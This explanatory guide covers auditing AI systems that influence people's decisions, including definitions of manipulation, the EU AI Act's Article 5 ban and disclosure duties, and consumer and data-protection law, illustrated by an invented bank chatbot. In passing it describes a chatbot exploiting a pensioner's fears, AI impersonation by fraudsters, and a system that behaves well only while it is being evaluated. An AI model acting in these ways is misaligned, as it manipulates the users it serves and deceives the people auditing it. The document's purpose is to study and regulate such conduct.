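# Auditing AI systems that influence human decisions: legal and ethical standards, the evidence regulators need, and social-engineering risk

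## What an audit of AI influence is

An audit of AI influence is a structured check of an AI system's effect on people against stated criteria, which usually come from a law or a technical standard. It ends in a reasoned finding about whether the system, or the organisation behind it, meets those criteria. Influence here means any effect on what a person believes, decides or does, including what they buy or disclose. A chatbot can influence people by recommending a savings account, and a social media feed can do so through the order in which it shows posts. Much of this influence is welcome. A program that puts maths exercises in a better order, for example, is useful because it influences the student.

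In an invented example, a bank runs a chatbot called the savings assistant, which has 400,000 monthly users, 12% of them over 70. The chatbot earns the bank commission on one product, from which customers cannot easily withdraw their money. Is it helping customers choose or manipulating them?

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and social engineering

Persuasion is influence that works openly, through reasons or appeals that a person can weigh and reject. The savings assistant would be persuading a customer if it explained the product's interest rate and withdrawal terms and recommended the product because of them.

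Manipulation undermines a person's ability to decide freely, usually covertly or by exploiting a weakness. For example, a customer mentions that she dreads becoming a burden to her children, and the chatbot keeps bringing up that fear until she signs.

Deception causes someone to hold a false belief, for instance that she can withdraw her money whenever she likes. It doesn't have to be intentional, because a chatbot that accidentally misstates the product terms leaves her with the same false belief as one instructed to lie.

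Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into giving up money, information or access. An example is a fraudster's program that poses as a savings assistant and asks a customer for her passcode.

These categories overlap, and writers use the words differently. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) counts deception as a special case of manipulation and points out that manipulation can also work through true statements. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. The paper also reports broad agreement that deception requires an intention to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. That definition is narrower than the one above and hard for an auditor to apply, because the auditor would have to establish what a chatbot "thinks". Some researchers use "persuasion" for every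 attempt to shape a belief or action that the target could resist, including manipulation, so a paper that reports a large persuasive effect may not address whether the effect was fair.

### Why the boundaries are disputed

Philosophers still disagree about what counts as manipulation between two people. The question is harder for AI systems, because their designers may not have intended the behaviour. Carroll and colleagues focus on manipulation that designers did not intend, and describe it along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

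A system has an incentive to influence people, in their sense, if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. A recommender rewarded for engagement may gain from making its users more predictable. Auditors cannot always identify such incentives from the stated objective, because a language model trained on internet text also learns from any manipulation the text contains. An incentive alone is weak evidence that a system influences people, since the system may never learn to act on it. In the savings assistant example, the commission gives the bank an incentive, but the chatbot has one in the technical sense only if sales, or something that tracks sales, were used in its training.

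Intent is even harder to assess. Carroll and colleagues attribute it to a system when one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. One formal version they discuss requires that the system had an alternative, and that the action it took was at least as good as any other, judged by its own goals and model of the world. Nobody can simply read a chatbot's model of the world out of the system. But without the intent requirement, a system that tries out actions during training and happens once on a harmful one would count as a manipulator.

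Covertness is the axis that Carroll and colleagues come closest to requiring. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but does not accept it. This leaves open what the person must fail to know for influence to be covert. A customer may not know how a chatbot picks its answers, what its training rewarded, or even that a machine is answering. Asking customers whether they know is an unreliable test, because people can be wrong about how a system works and the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

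People can also disagree about whether an influence is harmful. Making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, partly through inertia. This could be called beneficial manipulation, or criticised because it still bypasses deliberation. Any claim of harm also needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and choosing that comparison involves a value judgement. An auditor could compare the savings assistant's customers with people who read a leaflet, spoke to a human adviser, or left their money where it was.

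*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts influence by the process it uses, regardless of the conversation's result. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. The paper uses "persuasion" for both. It calls the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy a process harm, and the damage that follows from the person's changed belief or behaviour an outcome harm. Rational persuasion can cause an outcome harm without a process harm. For example, good arguments may convince someone to serve a child a nutritious meal that happens to contain an ingredient the child is allergic to.

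This approach is more convenient for an auditor because a transcript records at least part of the process, but it does not remove the difficulty. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", giving the example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for exercise while also shaming the client about their body. Appeals to emotion are especially hard to classify. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, gives emotional framing as an example of influence that works through something other than the merits of an argument. Carroll and colleagues observe that graphic warnings about smoking also work that way, yet it is far from obvious that these warnings manipulate anyone. El-Sayed and colleagues add that sound reasoning takes relevant emotions into account.

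The definitions also differ on hidden motives. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which offers a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots, treats the covert pursuit of an undisclosed objective as critical, although it does not require every feature in its taxonomy to be present. By that standard, a savings assistant that steered people toward the commission product without disclosing the commission would be a strong candidate for manipulation, even if everything it said were true. El-Sayed and colleagues' standard would still require the auditor to show that the chatbot exploited a bias or misrepresented something, perhaps by arguing that the silence was itself a misrepresentation.

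Consensus on how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence is not close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges this problem, so its section on manipulation also covers persuasion that some would regard as neutral or beneficial. Auditors still have to choose a definition before testing starts. For audits under EU law, the AI Act largely determines that definition, since its ban depends on the technique, the distorted decision and the significant harm together.

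### How an audit differs from other checks

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) notes that "audit" now covers many different ways of evaluating algorithms, and argues that an effective external audit has to reach an outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that others can act on it.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its auditing guidance in May 2026. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) use a stricter vocabulary, defining an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it fulfils the audit criteria. The criteria are the requirements, and the evidence is verifiable records, statements and other information relevant to them. The auditor compares the two to produce findings, then weighs all the findings together to reach a conclusion. If one criterion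 requires the savings assistant to state the withdrawal terms before it recommends the product, a sample of conversations is evidence, and "it often fails to do so" is a finding of nonconformity. ISO wrote this guidance for management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, objectives and processes. It allows other uses if the auditors have the specific competence the subject requires, which for influence would include competence in running experiments with people.

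*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. A test of how often a chatbot flatters its users is an evaluation, even if it has no pass mark. It becomes evidence in an audit when someone compares its result with a requirement.

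Much published work on AI auditing does not take that step. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, checked its corpus against three conditions: an independent auditor, systematic use of a standard, and an assessment of system-level risks. Most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and more than half of the documents did not specify the auditor. Over 66% were concepts or proposals. The review concludes that these audits look more like evaluations, which seems fair, though this is partly because the field is young.

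A certification is a certification body's formal statement, made after an audit, that an organisation or product meets a particular standard. Some high-risk systems go through a similar process under the AI Act, in which an independent organisation called a notified body assesses whether the system conforms to the Act (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). A certificate covers only what its standard covers, so a bank could hold one for a well-run management system even while its chatbot frightened pensioners into locking up their savings.

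A regulator's investigation is wider than a technical audit and rests on legal powers, whereas a private auditor generally sees only what the company has agreed to show. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), a study of how regulators could inspect social media platforms, treats technical auditing as one component alongside interviews and document review. According to the study, regulators need evidence of a company's policies, the processes by which staff carry them out, and the outcomes, as well as explicit powers to obtain that evidence.

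### First, second and third parties

Audits also differ by who performs them. In ISO's scheme, an organisation conducts a first-party audit on itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor is someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer checking a supplier. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent auditing organisation, such as a certification body, or a public authority. If the bank's own compliance team examined the savings assistant, that would be a first-party audit.

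Sources classify the audit differently when the bank hires a consultancy to do it. ISO's definition would make it a first-party audit, because the consultancy acts on the bank's behalf. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing under the AI Act, would call it second-party, because its definition of a third party excludes anyone with a contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would call the consultancy an "external" auditor and keep "third-party" for auditors the audited organisation did not hire. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Outsider Oversight* that some people would simply say "third-party".

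Sources also disagree about whether investigations by journalists and academics count as audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts journalists as third-party auditors, whereas Raji and colleagues say that such outside scrutiny, however valuable, is not conventionally an audit. Verma and colleagues use the word "audit" for the news organisation ProPublica's work revealing racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Raji and colleagues conclude that the specific arrangements deserve more attention than the label. This is surely right, because a reader learns little from the words "third-party audit" on a cover page without a statement of who chose the auditor, who paid, and what the auditor could see.

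### The EU AI Act

The main legal criteria come from the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe as the world's first comprehensive AI law. It regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose models, such as those behind the best-known chatbots, according to their capabilities. The EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026; it already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. The amendments were made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, and Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers them "more cosmetic than real". Most duties under the Act fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark,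 whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use, according to the definition reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The bank could therefore be a provider or a deployer of the savings assistant, depending on who developed the chatbot and whose name is on it. A customer who chats with it about her own money has neither role, because her use is personal.

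### Why documents and transcripts cannot settle it

An audit of AI influence examines a system's effect on people, most of which happens outside the system. A financial auditor, by contrast, can often find what they are examining in the records.

The bank's documents would show what it intended the savings assistant to do. The code might show what the software optimises, but the Ada Lovelace Institute lists the difficulty of seeing effects through code among the main drawbacks of a code audit. Transcripts get closer because they show what the chatbot said, but they don't show what the customer would have done without it. Simulated customers are cheap and can be run by the thousand, but they don't show this either, because a program that imitates a worried 74-year-old is at best a guess at how she would react.

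Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that an attempt at manipulation succeeds only if it changes a person's view, so testing only the model's outputs is insufficient. At Google DeepMind, they ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. They measured how often the model used manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how far people's beliefs or behaviour changed (efficacy). Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so an auditor cannot reliably infer harm by counting manipulative phrases in a transcript. Results also differed between countries and between topics such as health and finance, so a reassuring result in one setting may not hold in another.

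Measuring changes in people is not enough either, because the same change may come from manipulative tactics or from fair argument. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy because it doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose customers who use the savings assistant buy the commission product twice as often as those who don't. The assistant may have pressured them, or it may have explained a decent product well. The auditor needs evidence of both what the system did and what happened to the people, and then has to connect them.

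### The steps of the audit

The work falls into eight steps:

1. Work out which rules apply to the system and to the organisations behind it.
2. Turn the EU ban on manipulation into questions that evidence can answer.
3. Plan the audit with the help of risk-management and ethics standards.
4. Choose the auditor and secure access to the system.
5. Measure whether the system changes people's decisions.
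6. Treat the people in those tests ethically, with safeguards in place before the first session.
7. Test for social-engineering risk, including impersonation and phishing.
8. Present the evidence to a regulator in a form it can use.

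## Working out which rules apply

Before testing a system, an auditor has to establish which laws cover it. This depends mostly on what the system is, who supplies or uses it, whom it affects, and where those people are. An applicable rule may require an audit, a risk assessment or a disclosure before the system reaches anyone, or it may forbid a result without requiring anything in advance, as the EU's main rule on manipulation does.

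### A ban without an audit duty

Article 5 of the AI Act bans harmful manipulation by AI systems of every risk class, and has applied since 2 February 2025. It does not require anyone to test, document or certify anything, so a bank does not breach it merely by failing to examine its chatbot.

The 2026 amendments did not change this. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and come closer to a testing duty than the manipulation ban does. If a system was not built for such material but could foreseeably produce it, the provider must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to avoid the ban, and these would be hard to demonstrate without testing them. The manipulation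 ban has no equivalent clause. It can also apply because of a system's effect, whatever its objective, so the bank has a good reason to test the savings assistant, but any duty to do so must come from another provision.

### What the system is

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include most systems intended for a use listed in Annex III. The provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, test it, and complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. The list includes systems meant to sway votes and systems that recognise emotions, but it doesn't cover most chatbots that influence people.

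The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of worked examples, classes a campaign chatbot as high-risk if it simulates political dialogue to win support for a candidate. A tool that matches a voter's answers to the closest party is also high-risk. A neutral chatbot that tells people where and when to vote is not high-risk. Software that drafts slogans for a party to review and deliver isn't either, however manipulative the slogans are, because voters never interact with the system itself.

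Whether these systems count as high-risk depends on what the provider intends them to do. *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy's analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, reports that a general recommender system stays off the high-risk list even though the draft acknowledges that it can influence political opinions. A general-purpose chatbot may be on the list if nothing stops it from giving voting advice, but the analysis finds the draft unclear about how far this goes. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. An auditor can usually find the provider's intention in its documents and marketing, but relying on it risks leaving out the systems with the most users.

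Emotion recognition is on the list only if the system uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of a call centre that infers customers' emotions from vocal tone, pitch and volume, which is high-risk even if the company only wants satisfaction statistics. The savings assistant would probably fall outside the definition if it inferred a customer's anxiety from the words she typed, although those words might reveal more than her voice would. Typing rhythm is a harder case, because *Biometrics* treats keystroke patterns as biometric data when a system uses them to guess a customer's gender.

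The high-risk category closest to the savings assistant is credit scoring. The European Commission's *Essential Services* excludes from this category systems that assess whether a product suits a customer or that make personalised marketing offers, as long as they play no part in judging creditworthiness. Scoring a pensioner for a small consumer loan is therefore a high-risk use, but steering her into a hard-to-withdraw savings product is not, because the category was designed to cover access to credit, not bad sales advice.

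A high-risk system does not always need an outside auditor. Under Article 43 of the Act, the provider of a vote-influencing system assesses its own conformity. The provider of an emotion recognition system may do the same only if it has applied either harmonised standards (the official European technical standards for meeting the Act) or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise it needs an outside auditor, called a notified body. According to the European Parliament, only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared as of October 2026.

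None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also exempts systems already on the market on those dates unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A campaign chatbot could therefore operate during the French presidential election due in spring 2027 without a conformity assessment, and its provider could keep selling an unchanged version afterwards, although Article 5 would apply to it throughout.

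#### Disclosure duties

The Act's transparency rules, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. The postponement did not touch them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* points out. Article 50 imposes four duties:

- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
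- Providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
- Deployers must tell people when an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is operating on them.
- Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest and has had no human editorial control.

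A call centre that uses a system to infer emotions from voices must already tell callers that it does this, but the high-risk duties for that system do not take effect for another year.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain when the duty to disclose an AI applies. The duty covers customer-service chatbots and AI agents that negotiate or buy things for someone. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The duty does not cover recommender systems or human advisers who use an AI tool to help write to customers, so the bank could avoid it by having its advisers deliver the savings assistant's sales pitch.

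Disclosure also doesn't make a system lawful. The European Commission notes that a system can satisfy Article 50 and still fall under the bans in Article 5. A savings assistant that tells a customer it is an AI and then frightens them into signing has met the disclosure duty but may have broken the ban.

#### Online platforms

The Digital Services Act applies if the system is part of an online platform, meaning a service that stores users' content and spreads it to the public. Article 25 forbids platforms, except small ones, from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Such designs are commonly called dark patterns, and one example is a cancel button that users can reach only after clicking through several screens of appeals to stay. The rule has applied to platforms generally since February 2024.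 It requires no assessment in advance, and it does not apply where EU consumer law or data protection law already covers the practice.

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties once the Commission designates them. At least once a year they must assess systemic risks, including effects on elections, public health and users' mental well-being, and they must reduce the risks they find. They must also pay for an independent audit each year. This is the clearest audit duty in EU law that covers influence on the public. The bank's savings assistant is outside these rules because it talks privately to one customer at a time and does not spread anything to the public.

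### Who supplies it and who uses it

The bank's duties under the AI Act depend on whether it is the provider or the deployer of the savings assistant. According to the European Commission, the bank becomes a provider even if it only modifies an existing generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts the result into service under its own name. If it only uses another company's branded chatbot, that company is responsible for designing the AI disclosure. The bank is still answerable under consumer law for how it sells its products, so an auditor should check those duties too.

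The supplier's identity also affects which authority supervises an AI system. The 2026 amendments give the AI Office, a body within the Commission, exclusive responsibility for supervising many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. A bank that builds on someone else's model will normally deal with a national market surveillance authority.

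#### The model developer and the Code of Practice

If the savings assistant runs on one of the most capable general-purpose models, the developer of that model has duties that the bank does not. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

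The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Every signatory with such a model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs by "targeting large populations or ..." through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises conversations over several turns and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

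This definition is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of manipulation. It would cover a model that helped someone deceive a finance minister, but not one that helped a fraudster deceive a single pensioner, unless the same capability worked on a very large number of people. The Code sets no number, and it is doubtful whether one bank's 400,000 customers would count as a large population. A developer could therefore complete its assessment properly without learning how a bank's sales instructions change the model's behaviour. The bank should ask for the developer's results, but they will not cover this. Signing the Code also gives no presumption of conformity, which the European Parliament notes is reserved for harmonised standards.

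#### Fraudsters

The EU AI Act's scheme of providers and deployers is poorly suited to social engineering. A fraudster cannot count on the Act's exemption for personal use, because the European Commission treats any activity that regularly earns a person money as professional. If he used a cloned voice to pose as a bank customer's grandson, Article 50 would require him to tell the customer that the voice was a deepfake. He will not do that, and he will not commission an audit either. The useful duties fall on others, such as the companies that supply the voice generator and the model, and the customer's bank.

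### Whom it affects

If the people affected are consumers, the most important rule may be the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which doesn't mention AI. It has applied since December 2007 through each member state's own law, and it forbids traders to mislead consumers, pressure them aggressively, or otherwise treat them unfairly. For most practices, the test is whether the conduct causes, or is likely to cause, the average consumer to take a transactional decision she would not have taken otherwise. The directive bans some practices outright, with no need to show any effect.

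The Directive does not require significant harm. Suppose the savings assistant leads a customer to put €200 into the commission product by overstating its interest rate, and she loses a few euros. Her loss is probably too small for the AI Act's ban to apply, but the Directive still can. It also protects groups who are particularly vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. If a trader could reasonably foresee that its practice would distort only such a group's decisions, the authorities judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. About 48,000 of the assistant's monthly users are over 70, so an average across all 400,000 customers could hide an effect on older users that would decide the case.

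The Directive does not require an audit or risk assessment in advance. It is still often a better starting point than the AI Act for auditors of consumer chatbots, because its harm test is easier to meet and it applies whether a person, a web page or a language model misled the consumer.

Since 19 June 2026, Directive 2023/2673 has given consumers additional protection when they buy financial products at a distance. Traders must adequately explain the product before the contract, and customers using an online tool such as a chatbot have the right to reach a human. The Directive also forbids manipulative interface design in the sale of these products. An auditor can check much of this without an experiment, for example by asking the savings assistant for a human.

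Data protection law may require a risk assessment where the AI Act does not yet do so. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must complete a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. An assessment is more likely to be needed when the processing is large in scale, involves vulnerable people or uses new technology, and all three apply to the savings assistant. The assessment must cover risks to people's rights and freedoms, so it is reasonable to expect the bank to consider whether personalised conversations could exploit what customers reveal about themselves. The assessment does not have to measure whether the assistant changes customers' decisions.

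The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment would come later and cover fewer organisations. It would apply to the bank if the assistant began scoring customers for loans. According to the Future of Life Institute, the 2026 amendments allow a deployer to reuse the relevant parts of its data protection assessment.

Age also matters under Article 50. When a chatbot is likely to interact with the general public, the European Commission expects its provider to consider elderly people, children and people with disabilities when designing the AI notice, even if the chatbot isn't aimed at them, so a line of pale grey text under the chat window would be a poor choice for the savings assistant.

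### Where the people are

The AI Act applies to a provider outside the EU if people use its system's output in the EU. A bank in Zurich that offers the savings assistant to customers in Munich therefore has to comply. However, the European Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU should not by itself trigger the transparency duties.

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The Federal Trade Commission enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which already prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, even if no one intended to. Unfairness is harder to show because it requires substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Neither test requires an audit beforehand. The Commission has no jurisdiction over banks, so a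 US version of the savings assistant would instead fall under banking regulators and the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices.

Some states regulate companion chatbots, which offer users something like friendship. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human. They must report to the state annually from July 2027. Earlier versions of the bill required regular third-party audits, but the final law does not. New York has had a similar law since November 2025. California's law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't cover the savings assistant unless the bank gave it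 a more intimate role.

The United Kingdom also relies on general law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has prohibited unfair commercial practices since April 2025, much as the EU Directive does, and it also doesn't require audits. Banks face a stricter rule, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty. Since July 2023 it has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, monitor whether customers get them, and test important communications where appropriate. For the savings assistant, the Consumer Duty is closer to a duty to measure influence than anything in the AI Act, even though it doesn't single out AI.

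China requires more in advance. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require providers to review and assess their algorithms and the results regularly, and forbid designs that induce addiction or excessive spending. The rules cover generated content as well as ranked feeds. Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment, and the 2023 measures on generative AI repeat this requirement. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like chatbots, which would prohibit using emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions. An auditor of a companion service should check the current text before relying on the draft.

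### The rules for the savings assistant

Suppose the bank builds the assistant on another company's general-purpose model, runs it under its own name, and offers it by text to customers in one EU country. The table shows how the rules would apply to the bank in December 2026, and also covers the three other jurisdictions in case the bank expands.

| Question | Answer | Rule | Required of the bank in advance | Status |
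|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is it? | An AI system that may influence purchases | AI Act, Article 5 | Nothing, but manipulation that meets the Act's test is banned | Applies since February 2025 |
| | A chatbot that talks directly to customers and generates text | AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure that it is AI, and machine-readable marking of its output | Applies since August 2026; marking since December 2026 for older systems |
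| | Not a credit scorer, vote-influencer or emotion recogniser | AI Act, high-risk rules | Nothing, unless the bank adds one of these functions | Annex III duties start in December 2027 |
| | Not an online platform | Digital Services Act | Nothing | In force, but does not cover the assistant |
| Who supplies it? | The bank provides the system; another company provides the model | AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Nothing; the model developer assesses systemic risk if its model is in that class | Applies since August 2025; enforced since August 2026 |
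| Whom does it affect? | Consumers, about 48,000 of them over 70 | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Nothing, but misleading or aggressive selling is banned | Applies since 2007 |
| | Customers buying a financial product at a distance | Directive 2023/2673 | Adequate explanations and access to a human | Applies since June 2026 |
| | People whose personal data it processes | GDPR | Probably a data protection impact assessment | Applies since 2018 |
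| Where else? | United States | Dodd-Frank Act | Nothing under its general ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices | In force |
| | United Kingdom | Consumer Duty | Testing of important communications where appropriate, then monitoring of customer outcomes | In force since July 2023 |
| | China | Rules on recommendation algorithms | Regular review of the algorithm and its results | In force since March 2022 |

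## Turning the EU ban on manipulation into audit questions

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans an AI system only when all of the following conditions hold. Someone must supply or use the system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to one they would not otherwise have made. The distortion must cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. An auditor can turn each condition into a question, and if the answer to any of them is a firm "no", the ban does not apply.

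The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the main guide to the ban's wording. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that they also do not cover the bans that took effect in December 2026.

Besides the four conditions, the European Commission requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts this link as a fifth condition. Counting it separately is more useful for an auditor, because the link needs its own evidence. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are large, so a case that only just meets each condition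 is weak.

### Did someone supply or use the system?

This question is usually easy to answer for a product that customers already use. Supply includes making a system available in the EU for the first time as part of a business, and putting one's own system into service. The European Commission reads "use" to cover any time after supply and any misuse, even if nobody could have foreseen it.

Release records, contracts and logs can show which version customers talked to and who controlled it. The version matters because providers and deployers have to keep a system compliant throughout its life. A March audit of the savings assistant is poor evidence of how it behaved in June if the bank rewrote the assistant's instructions in between.

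The answer is "no" if the software is not an AI system. For example, a phone menu that only follows rules written by staff does not count as one. The answer is also "no" for a prototype that never left the laboratory, because the Act exempts research before release. Releasing a system under an open-source licence does not change the answer.

Providers and deployers are each responsible for what they control. The European Commission expects providers to exclude prohibited uses in their contracts and to build in "effective and verifiable" safeguards against misuse they can reasonably foresee. Deployers must not bypass those safeguards. If a model developer had trained its chatbot to avoid pressuring people, and a bank instructed it to keep trying until the customer agreed, the evidence would suggest that the bank was responsible.

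### Did it use a prohibited technique?

Subliminal techniques influence people who are unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effect on their decisions and opinions. The standard examples are images shown too briefly to see and sounds masked by other sounds, which a text chatbot cannot easily produce. But the European Commission also lists misdirection, which means drawing people's attention to one thing so that they miss another. A savings assistant might qualify if it kept customers comparing interest rates while the withdrawal terms scrolled past.

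Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed or objectively aim to undermine people's free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. The ban covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, according to the explanatory paragraph of the Act's preamble reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 29*. An auditor therefore does not have to prove covertness, the feature that Carroll and colleagues came closest to requiring, though it is useful evidence of manipulation under the Act.

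The ban uses the word "purposefully", but it doesn't require a human to intend the manipulation. The European Commission cites Carroll and colleagues' point that a system can learn manipulation from its training data, and adds that a system can also learn such tactics because they win approval from the people who rate its answers.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do, so a system can deceive people without anyone intending it. The European Commission's examples include a chatbot that impersonates a relative and a system that detects when it is being evaluated and behaves well only until the evaluation ends. Auditors' own tests could trigger that good behaviour, so they should compare the answers they get in testing with transcripts of real conversations.

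The European Commission does not treat incidental manipulative behaviour as banned, as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. A generative system that sometimes makes things up may also fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards, and kept the system out of sensitive contexts such as health, education and elections. The Commission doesn't mention banking there, but it is concerned with contexts where errors are likely to do serious harm, and selling a product that locks up someone's savings for years could well be one of them.

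To answer this question, an auditor can read a sample of conversations, the deployer's instructions to the model, and the records of any experiments on which messages sold best. A chatbot that mentions a customer's fears whenever the customer hesitates is following a pattern, even if nobody wrote it down, whereas one badly timed mention in ten thousand conversations looks incidental. The finding would not hold if the chatbot generally stated the important terms before making a recommendation and dropped a subject when the customer asked it to.

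### Did the technique distort a decision?

Material distortion is a substantial effect on behaviour, which the European Commission contrasts with minor influence and lawful persuasion. To make an informed decision, people must understand the available options, the risks and benefits of each, and, unusually, how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. Few chatbot customers could explain those effects, so an auditor who applied this requirement literally would find impairment almost everywhere. It makes more sense to ask whether the technique left customers substantially less able to make an informed decision than they would have been without it.

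#### Objective or effect

The Act covers systems whose objective is to distort behaviour and systems that have that effect without intending it. The objective may belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself. It rarely appears in the instructions for use, so internal emails, sales targets and the rewards used in training are better places to look. An objective alone does not prove a breach, because an attempt with no prospect of working is unlikely to cause the harm that the ban requires.

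If a system has no such objective, its effect can be enough. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems meant to modify behaviour, and the wider wording followed amendments from the European Parliament, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Recital 29 adds that the provider or deployer need not intend significant harm. A bank therefore cannot defend its chatbot just by proving that nobody intended harm.

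#### Capacity to distort

The ban can apply before a system has actually distorted anyone's behaviour. The European Commission borrows this rule from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and asks for sufficient indications that the system is likely to distort behaviour or capable of doing so, based on all the circumstances, scientific knowledge, and what is known about its real-life impact.

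A system may be capable of something it hardly ever does, so "capable" does not mean "likely". The Commission's reading also demands less of authorities than the text of Article 5, where "reasonably likely" qualifies only the harm. An auditor who shows that real customers changed their decisions has evidence that works under either reading. An auditor who shows only that the system can change decisions should say so and report how often it used the technique outside the test.

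#### The average person

Authorities generally judge distortion by its effect on an average individual in the group the system targets. Consumer law treats the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, taking social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. But in *Compass Banca*, a judgment of November 2024, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions.

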